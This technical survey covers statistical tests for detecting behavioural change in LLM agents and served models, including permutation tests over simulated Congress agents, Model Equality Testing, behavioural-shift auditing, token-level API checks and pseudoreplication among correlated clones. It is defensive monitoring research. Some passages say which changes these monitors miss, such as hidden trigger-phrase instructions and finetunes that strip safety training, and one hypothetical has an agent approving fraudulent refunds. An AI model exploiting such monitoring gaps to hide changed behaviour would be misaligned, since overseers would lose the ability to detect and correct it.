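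To check whether the group test agrees with the agent-level test, they combined the agent-level p-values in each interval using Fisher's method and compared the result with the group test's p-value. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.69 for Republicans (p = 0.001), 0.43 for Democrats (p = 0.043) and 0.62 for all agents (p = 0.005). The Democrats' figure means that the two tests put about seven in ten pairs of intervals in the same order, compared with five in ten expected by chance.

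This agreement is useful to an operator who wants to replace thousands of slow agent-level calculations with one fast group test. The tests would have disagreed if the agents had mostly traded places, because the agent-level test would have detected changes that the group test missed. As with the embedding models, though, the tests can agree on the order of the intervals without agreeing on which were significant.

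Both tests use the same answers and the same joint space, so their agreement does not independently confirm that the agents changed. If a software fault had made the agents retrieve the wrong tweets in October 2020, both tests would have found large shifts before and after that date, and their results would have agreed very well.

### How much depends on the number of tweets

Bridgeford and Helm repeated the group analysis with one, two and three retrieved tweets per question. The rank correlations of the group statistics were 0.812 between one and two tweets, 0.831 between one and three, and 0.874 between two and three. They conclude that the broad pattern over time holds, but the exact size of the statistics depends moderately on the number of tweets retrieved.

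These correlations are clearly lower than the ones they found when they changed the embedding model, which were above 0.99. They expected this, because a new embedding model only changes how the same answers are measured, whereas an extra tweet in effect creates a different agent, whose answers can differ. The choice of two tweets therefore affects which periods appear to have the largest shifts. The timing argument also depends on the pandemic intervals standing out equally however many tweets the agents read, and the correlations don't show whether they do.

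A check on whether the agents read relevant tweets compared the retrieved tweets with random tweets by the same member. On a scale where 1 means identical direction in the embedding space, the median gain in similarity to the question was 0.105 for health, 0.154 for politics and 0.089 for candy. The gain was positive for every member and question. But this is almost guaranteed if the software picks tweets by the same similarity score, as in the original Congress system, because the most similar tweets will score higher than a random one even if none of them is about candy.

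### What the pandemic explains

Bridgeford and Helm argue that the timing of the change and its concentration in health questions leave causation as one of the few remaining explanations. They cite Hill's *The environment and disease* (1965), a classic lecture on how to judge whether an association is causal. Hill's nine viewpoints include specificity, which is the reason for having control topics. But Hill also warned, in a passage that *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* quotes, that none of the nine can bring "indisputable evidence" for or against a cause.

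The pandemic very plausibly changed the agents' answers about health, because members of Congress often tweeted about it and the agents read their tweets. *Partisan Differences in Twitter Language Among US Legislators During the COVID-19 Pandemic* analysed more than 300,000 tweets by legislators from January to October 2020. Democrats wrote relatively more about testing and public health guidelines, and Republicans about vaccine development and hospital equipment.

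The questions were also likely to bring out this change. Bridgeford and Helm asked ChatGPT for health topics that had been relevant between 2016 and 2025, so it could write questions with the pandemic in mind. One was about how perceptions of risk influenced compliance with quarantine measures. No member had tweeted about COVID-19 quarantines in 2018, but many had by late 2020. The experiment is therefore best understood as a positive control, a check that the method can find a change that almost certainly happened. The method passed this check on real text, which the simulations could not show.

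The experiment does not establish that the detected changes mirror documented shifts in political opinion, although Bridgeford and Helm conclude this in their summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. A member who has always wanted more money for hospitals might tweet about rural clinics in 2018 and ventilators in 2020. The agent's answers would move in the joint space even though the member's opinion had stayed the same. Tone can have a similar effect. *Meaningful messaging* (Box-Steffensmeier and Moses, 2021) found clear partisan differences in the tone of members' messages about COVID-19.

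The base model also weakens the link to real opinions, because it may add knowledge from after the date an agent is meant to be speaking. In a published example, the agent for Representative Brendan Boyle answers the quarantine question as of 1 April 2020. The retrieved tweet shown urges social distancing and recalls a parade in Boyle's home town that spread disease a century earlier. The agent answers that seeing COVID-19 take lives persuaded many people to follow the guidelines, which sounds like hindsight. The model came out in 2024, so it may have supplied this itself, and it could do the same for an agent meant to be speaking in 2018.

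Another limitation is that all 99 agents run on the same model and respond to the same pandemic, so they do not provide 99 separate confirmations that the method tracks outside events. Bridgeford and Helm call for tests with other agents and other events. Testing the method on an immigration crisis, with health as one of the controls, would add more evidence than simulating another hundred members of Congress.

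Because the agents are simulated, researchers could also go beyond a natural experiment by deleting every tweet about COVID-19 from the databases and asking the health questions again. This would take about 42 hours on the same hardware. If the cluster of large shifts disappeared, that would show those tweets caused it. To check for false positives, researchers could ask the same agents the same questions twice with identical tweets.

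## How testing a group differs from testing one model

Bridgeford and Helm tested their simulated politicians individually and in groups. The calculations look alike, but the sample in a test of one model or agent consists of its answers, while the sample in a group test consists of agents. Collecting more answers therefore enlarges the sample only when testing one model or agent.

Using a test built for one model to decide whether a kind of agent has changed can produce false positives. Suppose an operator has 40 agents that each approve about half of all refund requests. Between March and September, each agent's approval rate drifts up or down at random, typically by 5 percentage points, while the distribution of rates across agents of this kind stays the same. The average rate of the 40 agents will typically drift by 5/√40 = 0.8 points. If the operator pools the 100,000 answers from each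 month and runs the one-model test, any difference above about 0.44 points counts as significant, because sampling error is small with so many answers. The operator would then report a change about 59% of the time. Although these 40 agents did change, it would be wrong to conclude that agents of this kind had changed in general.

### When individual and group tests disagree

The table shows three ways 40 agents might change. Each agent has one score, and its estimated change has a standard error of 1. The percentages are approximate chances of detecting the change at the 0.05 level.

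| What happens | Testing each agent, with a Bonferroni correction | Combining the 40 p-values with Fisher's method | Testing the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty agents go from 0 to 10, and twenty from 10 to 0 | Detects it | Detects it | Nothing to detect |
| One agent moves by 10 | Detects it | 20% | Cannot detect it |
| All agents rise by 0.5 | 12% | 28% | 89%, using the average move |

In the first row, every agent has changed, but the group has the same scores as before.

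In the second row, the group test misses the change no matter how far the agent moves. The swap test's statistic δ is an average over pairs of agents, and a pair contributes only if both agents moved. If agent j stays where it was, its March and September points are the same, so the four distances in h(i, j) cancel out. With only one moving agent, δ is therefore 0 for the real labels and after every swap, and the p-value is 1. If all the other agents stay exactly where they were, at least six agents must move before the p-value can fall below 0.05. This is reasonable for a group test, since one agent out of 40 is only one observation about the group, but the operator's customers may care a great deal about that one agent.

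The third row shows the opposite result. A rise of 0.5 is only half of one agent's standard error. Without a correction, the operator would flag about three agents, when chance alone would produce two. But the average of the 40 changes has a standard error of only 1/√40 = 0.16, so the shared rise is more than three standard errors from zero. The energy distance may do worse than the average move here, as it did when six agents each took a small step.

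### "Some agent changed" is a different claim

Fisher's method combines the individual results, but it doesn't turn them into a group test. It tests the null hypothesis that no agent has changed:

H₀: P(*q*) is the same in March and September, for every agent and every query

If a group keeps the same members, its distribution of behaviour can change only if at least one agent changes. However, some agents can change without changing the group's distribution.

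Fisher's method also ignores direction, so two agents that move in opposite directions provide as much evidence as two that move the same way. This is why it detects a small shared rise only 28% of the time. It does poorly when only one agent has changed because 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value below about 0.001. The same limit means that the Bonferroni correction only just detects that change, with a corrected p-value of 40 × 0.001 = 0.04.

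A significant swap test supports the claim that some agent changed, provided that the replicates are independent and equal in number at both dates. If no agent has changed, each agent's March and September answers come from the same distributions, so under these conditions its two points are exchangeable. A claim about the distribution across agents of this kind needs stronger assumptions about how agents change.

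### Testing one agent in the joint space

For a single agent, Bridgeford and Helm use the distance between its March point and its September point as the test statistic. Swapping the two labels would leave this distance unchanged, so they shuffle the agent's replicates instead:

1. For each query, pool the agent's 25 March answers and 25 September answers, and deal them at random into two new sets of 25.
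2. Average each new set, and place the two resulting points on the map using the original axes.
3. Measure the distance between these two points.
4. Repeat many times, and calculate the p-value from the number of shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one.

The 50 answers to a single query can be divided in more than 10¹⁴ ways, so a test of one agent can give a very small p-value. In the group test, the number of agents limits how small the p-value can be.

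The other agents' answers stay as they are, but they still affect the result because they help determine the map's axes. In a simulation with 10 queries and 25 replicates, the power to detect a change in one agent rose from 55% to 90% as the number of agents on the map rose from 2 to 100. The extra agents probably help by showing the directions in which agents really differ, so that the map leaves out more of the noise, although they provide no information about whether this agent changed.

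Dropping dimensions can also hide the change, especially if only one agent makes it. Suppose the 80 points typically lie 1 unit from the centre along one axis, so that its eigenvalue is about 80. If a single agent moves in a new direction, for example by starting to answer in Spanish, it must move about 9 units before that direction has an equally large eigenvalue. If it moves less, the new direction could be one of those dropped.

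A simpler test would shuffle the replicates in the same way but measure the distance between the agent's two full tables of averages, without making a map. It would need no other agents and would not discard any direction of variation, but it would include the noise in all 76,800 numbers. Bridgeford and Helm did not compare their test with this one, so it is unclear how much the map helps when testing a single agent.

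### Why it gives too many false positives

With a cut-off of 0.05, the agent-level test wrongly flagged 5% to 10% of unchanged agents in most of the simulations. The problem is probably how the software chose the map's axes. It fitted them to the real answers, including any chance difference between the agent's March and September answers. The axes therefore fit the real data slightly better than the shuffled data, which makes the real distance look a little too large. Bridgeford and Helm give a different explanation, that shuffling one agent's replicates changes the table of distances and therefore the geometry of the map, but the test keeps the axes fixed.

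Their remedy is to split the replicates at random. One half determines the axes, and the other half provides both the real distance and the shuffled ones. The axes then have no special connection to the real arrangement of the answers being tested. In a simulation with 25 agents and 10 queries, the two versions performed as follows:

| Replicates | False positives, unsplit | False positives, split | Power, unsplit | Power, split |
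|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.040 | 0.828 | 0.683 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 0.047 | 0.905 | 0.780 |
| 50 | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.971 | 0.936 |

Splitting reduces the false-positive rate to about 5%. It also reduces power, slightly with 50 replicates but substantially with fewer. The split test with 20 replicates detected fewer changes than the unsplit test with 10, although part of the unsplit test's advantage comes from its higher false-positive rate.

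Bridgeford and Helm also say that more replicates would remove the excess false positives that occur without splitting. The table doesn't support this, since the false positive rate without splitting is about 7% in every row. In a second class of unchanged agents, the rate fell from 9.8% with 10 replicates to 7.0% with 20, but was still 7.2% with 50.

For the members of Congress, they used the unsplit test with 25 replicates and accepted the extra false positives, because avoiding them would have quadrupled the amount of computation. Each topic involved 99 agents and 13 intervals, or 1,287 tests. If nothing had changed, a 5% rate would produce about 64 false positives and a 7% rate about 90. The extra false positives can't easily explain why the health results stood out during the pandemic, since they should affect all intervals. But the test itself could produce a slight surplus of small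 p-values on any topic.

The simulations checked the false-positive rate only at a cut-off of 0.05, so the rate is uncertain at the Bonferroni cut-off for 40 tests, which is 0.05/40 = 0.00125. One way to check this cut-off is to collect two batches of answers in the same week, when no agent should have changed, and see how small the p-values get. Bridgeford and Helm similarly suggest using periods without meaningful change to correct the test.

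### What the computation costs

Both tests use the same answers, but the agent-level test does much more work per shuffle. It recalculates the distances from the shuffled agent's points to every point on the map, which takes roughly

N × T × M × p

operations for N agents, T dates, M queries and embeddings of p numbers. For 40 agents, two dates and 100 queries, that is about 6 million. Testing all 40 agents with 1,000 shuffles each takes about 250 billion operations. The group test reuses its distances and needs only about N² = 1,600 operations per shuffle, or 1.6 million in total.

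The computation is manageable for a small study. An ordinary computer can do 250 billion simple operations in minutes, and collecting the answers will usually cost far more. However, with 99 members of Congress as the agents and 14 dates, testing every agent over every interval takes about 140 trillion operations per topic, assuming 1,000 shuffles.

Most of the work of recalculating the distances for every shuffle looks avoidable, although Bridgeford and Helm say the recalculation is necessary. An agent's position on fixed axes depends only on the average of its replicates, so the software could calculate each replicate's contribution to that position once and then shuffle those few numbers instead of the full embeddings. This should give practically the same test with a small fraction of the computation.

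### Model Equality Testing

Most tests for a single model compare its answers directly, without placing the model on a map. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks whether companies that rent out Meta's Llama models serve the same model that Meta published. It tests whether a company's answers come from the same distribution as those from a trusted copy. To check whether an agent has changed since March, an operator could use its March answers in place of the trusted copy's.

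Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), with each point now representing an answer instead of an agent. To measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, they count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or word fragment):

k(y, y′) = number of positions i at which yᵢ = y′ᵢ

If each word is one token, "Your refund is approved" matches "Your refund is denied" in three positions, but matches "Your full refund is approved" only in the first, because the extra word shifts everything after it. The measure doesn't account for meaning, so harmless rewording can affect it strongly. But because the test compares whole sets of answers, it can detect the change in the shoe-returns agent, which averaging the embeddings hides.

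With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, including hidden watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The test was weak when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It had more than 50% power to detect a model trained further on 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

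Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 as different. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, for example, was about as far from Meta's model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The test can do much worse against subtler substitutions. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that its power stayed below 0.2 when a smaller model was replaced with a quantized version of itself. They also warn that differences in the software that runs a model can cause false alarms. But low power against quantization may matter little to an operator who cares about what agents do for customers, because Cai and colleagues found that quantized models generally scored about the same as the originals on standard benchmarks.

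### Betting on a change larger than the tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, address the problem of harmless changes directly. They first choose a behaviour, such as toxicity, and a program that scores each answer between 0 and 1. Their null hypothesis allows a small change:

H₀: distance between the old and new score distributions ≤ ε

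The tolerance ε is the largest change that the auditor is willing to ignore.

The test works like a series of bets against this hypothesis. An imaginary bettor starts with wealth W₀ = 1. For each new prompt, both versions of the model answer, and the bettor's wealth changes according to

W_t = W_(t−1) × S_t

S_t = (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network whose output lies between −½ and ½. The software trains it on earlier prompts to tell old scores from new ones, then uses it to bet on the next prompt. The auditor reports a change as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-positive rate of 5%.

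Suppose φ gives 0.1 for every old score and −0.1 for every new one. With no tolerance, each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.2, so the wealth passes 20 after 17 prompts. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the multiplier falls to 1.2/e^0.1 ≈ 1.086, and the wealth passes 20 after 37 prompts.

Richter and colleagues define the distance as the largest average difference φ(old score) − φ(new score) that any network of the chosen type could achieve. If the null hypothesis is true, this distance is at most ε, so the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε. That is never more than 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about such bets, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The auditor can therefore check the result after every prompt without raising the false-positive rate.

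In one experiment, Richter and colleagues trained three models further to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and false positives stayed below 5%.

The tolerance was the measured size of a change considered acceptable. For toxicity, one choice was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. For translation, it was 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with a plain prompt and Llama 3 with a prompt that included examples. With that tolerance, the test detected a switch to Aya 23, a model that translates much better, in nearly every run after only 100 samples.

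This test can detect only changes that the scoring program measures, so an audit of toxicity won't reveal that an agent has started approving fraudulent refunds. Richter and colleagues say that the test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a hidden instruction that takes effect only after a particular phrase. If the wealth never reaches 20, the change may still exceed the tolerance, and showing that it doesn't would take an equivalence test.

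A tolerance would also be useful for groups, because even a trivial change makes the group test's null hypothesis false. But to support a conclusion about agents, the bettor would have to place one bet per agent, so a group of 40 allows only 40 bets. Betting on every answer from every agent would repeat the mistake of pooling their answers.

### Tests that need only one token

Log probability tracking, the method behind the 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints, uses almost no text. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which show how close each was to being chosen. The test statistic is

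S = average over tokens of | average log probability before − average log probability after |

To get a p-value, they shuffle the individual responses between the two dates. The sample again consists of responses from one model.

Log probability tracking detected changes better than Model Equality Testing in a comparison on 290 slightly altered models. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. The AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

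For the commercial endpoints, the test compared each 24-hour window with the next. It flagged a change when the statistic was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, instead of using p-values. This rule is cautious, but its false-positive rate is unknown, so nobody can say how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Of the 37, 34 involved models whose weights are public.

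In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. They therefore developed B3IT, which needs only the token itself. They request answers at temperature zero, a setting at which the software should always choose the most likely token. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical differences between requests determine which one appears. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

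To find border inputs, the method sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. The simplest version of the test reports a change if a token appears at one date but not at the other. But with only three new answers to one border input, an unchanged model with two equally likely tokens would give the same token all three times 25% of the time (2 × (½)³), and the test would wrongly report a change. In practice, the method uses five border inputs and averages the differences between the old and new token frequencies.

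On altered versions of nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best method that uses only the text, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. For the monitoring, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirms one of these changes. On that date, the company began sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger model.

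### What these tests count as a change

One-token tests are sensitive partly because they react to almost anything that affects the model. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware or software. One of their 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same.

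Changes in infrastructure can be harmful, though. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept its software from choosing the most likely tokens. Some users got Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and the bug went undetected for weeks.

Karvonen and colleagues deal with harmless variation by including it in the null hypothesis. They run a trusted copy of the model on every kind of hardware they consider acceptable, and flag a provider only if its answers differ by more than these runs do. The provider and the tester also use the same random seed, so more than 98% of tokens should match exactly. This lets the test detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. But the test needs a trusted copy of the model, which an operator who rents a closed model doesn't have.

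Another option is to change what the test measures. If the kernel only records whether an answer passes an automatic check, the test detects only changes in the pass rate, as Gao and colleagues note. With their usual, broader kernel, differences in accuracy explained only about 39% of the variation in MMD across pairs of endpoints on a coding task. In some pairs, both models usually failed, but in different ways.

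The joint space should be less sensitive to wording, so quantization might often move an agent very little. Bridgeford and Helm did not test this.

A test of the base model can also miss large changes in an agent's behaviour. Log probability tracking or B3IT, applied to the model behind the simulated members of Congress, would correctly have found no change in the model from 2018 to 2024, even though the agents' answers about health had changed a great deal.

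### Choosing a test

| Test | What counts as the sample | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group test in the joint space | Agents | A change in how behaviour is distributed across agents | Agents trading places, or one agent changing |
| Agent-level test in the joint space | One agent's answers | A change in that agent's average answers | Changes on axes the map drops, or around an unchanged average |
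| Model Equality Testing | One model's answers | Many changes in wording, including harmless ones | Some quantized models |
| Behavioural shift auditing | One model's scored answers | A change in a chosen behaviour beyond a tolerance | Any behaviour that the scores don't measure |
| Log probability tracking | One model's log probabilities | Very small changes to the model | Changes in an agent's tools or data |
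| B3IT | One model's first tokens | Very small changes to the model | Changes in an agent's tools or data |

A company that uses one of the operator's 40 agents needs an agent-level test. If the company worries about one specific behaviour, behavioural shift auditing is a better choice because it ignores changes in style and allows a tolerance for small changes in that behaviour.

The operator needs a group test to make a general claim about agents of this kind, such as that a new training method makes them more generous. Forty separate test results can't support that claim, even if most are significant, because the agents may have changed in different directions.

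Operators often need both the group test and agent-level tests. If the group test finds a change, agent-level tests with Holm's correction can show which agents to inspect. If it finds none, agent-level tests are still worth running when a failure in a single agent would be serious. Both analyses can use the same answers, so the second requires no further calls to the agents. But with 25 replicates per query, the split version leaves only 12 for the test, so an operator who plans to use it would do better to collect more replicates from the start.

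One-token tests are most useful between these larger studies. If all 40 agents run on the same rented model, one inexpensive hourly test can check that model for all of them. If it raised an alarm, the operator could put the full query set to all 40 agents without waiting until September. The operator would still need the scheduled test, because the hourly test would not detect an outdated database or a broken search tool.

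## When agents are not independent of one another

If the operator's 40 agents all run on the same rented model, one update can change them all at once. The group test then counts that update as 40 separate pieces of evidence. How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to conclude.

### One coin per agent

The swap test flips a separate coin for each agent, which makes sense only if the agents' changes are independent when the null hypothesis is true. Suppose two agents share a base model, and an update is equally likely to make both more generous or both stricter. Each agent is exchangeable by itself, because a rise in generosity is as likely as a fall, but the two are not jointly exchangeable under separate swaps, because they always move in the same direction. In half of the relabellings, one agent rises and the other falls, which the update never causes.

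A related test randomly reverses blocks of a time series instead of swapping agents' dates. According to *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026), this test is exact if the blocks are independent of one another and each is equally likely to run in either direction.

Suppose an update makes all 40 agents approve two more refunds. If the operator tests the average change, the exact p-value is 2/2⁴⁰, or about one in 550 billion, even though all 40 changes have a single cause. If updates are as likely to make agents stricter as more generous, the agents have no tendency to change in either direction, but every such update would still produce an equally small p-value.

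Real agents also change partly independently of one another, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the changes of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, and the average change over many half-years is zero. If the changes follow a bell curve, a test of the average change with a cut-off of 0.05 gives a false positive about 15% of the time with 10 agents, 39% with 40 and 57% with 99. The rate rises with the number of agents because a larger group gives a more precise estimate of the shared part of the change.

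### Where the dependence comes from

A shared base model is the most obvious source, and even agents from different companies can share one.

Agents can also share an environment. The Congress agents ran on one unchanging model, but Bridgeford and Helm point out that the members of Congress answer each other publicly, debate the same bills and react to the same news, all of which affects their tweets. The simulated agents used to check the false-positive rate have no such links, and those in the null class do not change. The rate of about 5% therefore doesn't apply to a group whose behaviour shifts back and forth in response to shared events.

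A shared measurement run can have the same effect even if no agent has changed. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) describes laboratory experiments in which all the tanks for one treatment share a heating or filtration system. If that system fails, the failure looks like an effect of the treatment. Similarly, if the operator collects all the September answers on an afternoon when a search tool is down, all 40 agents may seem to have changed. Spreading each month's replicates over several days limits the effect of a single outage.

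The last source of dependence is interaction. Agents that exchange messages can pass on a habit or a mistake, so a change that begins in one agent may reach many others.

Each agent's position in the joint space also depends on the other agents' answers, because all the answers help determine the axes. This dependence does not invalidate the swap test, because a swap leaves the space unchanged.

### Two conclusions from one p-value

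Suppose a researcher wants to know whether leaves rot faster 1 metre down in a lake than 10 metres down, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. According to Hurlbert, a significant difference would show only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. The unit of replication, which the researcher must repeat independently, is the spot, not the bag. Hurlbert used the term "pseudoreplication" for counting the wrong unit and then running a significance test.

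For the operator, March and September are like the two spots. A small p-value could support either of two conclusions:

- These agents behaved differently on the two dates.
- Agents of this kind change over such a period.

The claim about these agents requires only that their answers are independent and that the measurement conditions are the same at both dates. A shared update did change the agents, so detecting it is not a false positive for this claim.

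A claim about what usually happens in six months needs a sample of periods as well as a representative sample of agents. March to September is only one period. Even 40 agents on 40 different models give only one observation of a half-year if the same election or news story affects them all. The Congress experiment covers 13 intervals, so its sample size for such a claim is at most 13, not 99.

Many operators want a conclusion about similar agents over the same six months. If one update changed all 40 agents, the result should also apply to similar agents on the same model, but it does not apply to agents on other models.

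Taking more samples from the same treated units, instead of treating more units, makes a false conclusion more likely. Hurlbert imagines a field whose two halves have 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that doesn't affect beetles and counts the beetles in samples from both halves. A t test gives a false positive 6% of the time with 3 samples per half and 16% with 30, and the rate approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. If the researcher instead sprays small plots chosen at random across the whole field, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are. Hurlbert surveyed 176 field experiments and found this error, which he calls pseudoreplication, in 27% of them and in 48% of those that used significance tests.

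Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that concern about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence. But Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication by whether an analysis fits a claim, so the same data may support one claim but not another. In a reply to critics twenty years later, Hurlbert also noted that some experiments without replicated treatments still allow valid tests. Similarly, the operator's data can support a claim about these 40 agents even if they reveal very little about half-years in general.

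### How much correlated agents are worth

If every agent's change has the same variance, and any two changes have the same correlation, the average change of n agents has a variance of

(variance of one agent's change / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The factor on the right is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent agents that would give as much information about the average. For 99 agents with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 98 × 0.1 = 10.8, so the effective sample size is about nine. With the same correlation, it is about eight for 40 agents and nine for 80, and it cannot exceed ten however many agents are added.

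Correlation between agents matters only when their changes are correlated. Two agents on the same model may give similar answers in both months, but pairing each agent's later answers with its earlier ones removes that stable similarity.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied a standard correction from the social sciences to AI benchmarks, where questions often come in related groups. The clustered standard error is

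√( SE² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs in the same cluster of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the scores within a cluster are always the same, each cluster counts as one observation. If the scores are unrelated, the correction is close to zero. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, against 0.44 without the correction. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements these methods for evaluators.

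The operator can use the same formula for the average move along one axis, treating each agent's change as the score and each base model as a cluster. But the formula needs many clusters. If all 40 agents run on one model, the terms cancel and the clustered standard error is exactly zero, even though the operator has seen only one update and can't know precisely what updates usually do.

### Clones with and without conversation

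*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu) describes a controlled experiment on interaction. Each run had eight clones of one model, Qwen3-122B-FP8, with the same system prompt and settings. The clones had to divide either a $10 million community grant (the Greenfield scenario) or a company's $5 million fund for adopting AI (the Riverton scenario). Four clones got a private brief favouring one set of priorities, and the other four got a brief favouring another.

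In the interaction condition, the clones then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, always with clones that had the same brief. In the control condition, they got the briefs but never talked. Before and after, each clone answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. A clone's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five trait scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the drift over the eight clones in a run and treated each run as one observation.

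| Average drift | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs only (5 runs) | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Briefs and 30 rounds of reasoning alone (5 runs) | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Briefs and 30 rounds of conversation (8 runs) | 1.680 | 1.625 |

Interaction raised the drift by 0.917 in Greenfield (exact p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, so 0.0008 is the smallest possible p-value. Repeating the questionnaire at temperature zero gave larger differences of 1.227 and 1.094.

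When each clone reasoned alone, making the same number of calls as in the interaction condition but with no partner, about three-quarters of the shift still appeared. The remaining differences between conversation and reasoning alone, 0.230 and 0.200, could easily be chance (p = 0.143 and 0.392). Much of the drift therefore seems to come from writing at length about the budget, which doesn't make one clone depend on another.

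Zheng and colleagues also compared the interaction and briefs-only conditions on five other models, with three runs per condition in each scenario. Averaged over the two scenarios, the effect of interaction was positive for all five models, ranging from 0.094 for GPT-4.1-mini to 3.125 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Five positive results out of five have a one-sided p-value of 0.031, but the DeepSeek runs with and without interaction used different model identifiers, and without DeepSeek the p-value would be 0.0625. In larger follow-up tests on five models, two showed a significant effect in both scenarios and one in Riverton only. The effect was small for GPT-4.1-mini, and the GLM-4.7-Flash results were uninformative because the model answered the questionnaire almost at random.

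Drift is not the same as dependence, though. If conversation shifted every clone in every run by the same amount, the drift would be large, but clones from the same run would be no more alike than clones from different runs. The intraclass correlation measures that extra similarity:

| Correlation within runs | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs only | 0.129 | 0.043 |
| Briefs and conversation | −0.079 | 0.034 |

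In both scenarios, the correlation was lower when agents talked to one another than when they didn't. The largest design effect, 1.91, occurred among clones that never talked. With only five or eight runs per condition, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.07 to 0.09, so none of the four is clearly different from zero.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate, however many agents it contains. This rule is stricter than their data require. Counting eight clones as one assumes a correlation of 1 between them, but at the measured correlations, the 64 interacting clones in each scenario gave as much information as 52 to 64 independent ones.

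The rule is still a sensible precaution. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a correlation of 0.1, which would matter a great deal in a population of 99. The personality questionnaire may also be poor at detecting dependence. When the clones described their views on the budget, those that talked to each other became more alike in their wording over the 30 rounds, while those that reasoned alone did not. An embedding model may detect shared wording, so interacting agents could be more strongly correlated in a joint space than on a questionnaire.

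The choice of unit also changed some of the results. Without conversation, clones with briefs drifted less in Greenfield than clones without briefs. The p-value for this difference was 0.014 with clones as the unit and 0.125 with runs as the unit. Part of the gap reflects the lower power of the run-level test, which compared only five runs with three.

### Swapping whole clusters

If the operator knows which agents are likely to change together, the simplest fix is to group them into clusters and toss one coin per cluster to decide whether to swap the before and after data for all of its agents or for none. *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) applies this rule to a related test that uses random signs, giving every observation in a block the same sign. The test's false-positive rate approaches its intended level as the sample grows.

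In the group test, two agents in the same cluster then always swap together, so their contribution h(i, j) to δ never changes sign. The p-value therefore depends only on whether agents in *different* clusters moved in similar ways.

Suppose the 40 agents run on eight base models, five on each, and updates to different models are unrelated. If the shared part of each agent's change varies as much as its individual part, swapping each agent's before and after results separately gives a false positive about a quarter of the time in a test of the average change. Swapping the results of all five agents on a model together lowers the rate to 5% or less, provided that upward and downward changes are equally likely.

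Testing by cluster makes the sample much smaller. The lowest possible p-value now depends on the number of clusters, and with five or fewer it is above 0.05. If all the agents share one model, the p-value is always 1. That is the right result if the question is about updates in general, because the operator has seen only one update.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has a similar shortage of rearrangements, so it fixes a minimum effect size in advance and uses the p-value only as supporting evidence. An operator with four base models could do the same, for example by deciding beforehand that an average change of at least two refunds would matter.

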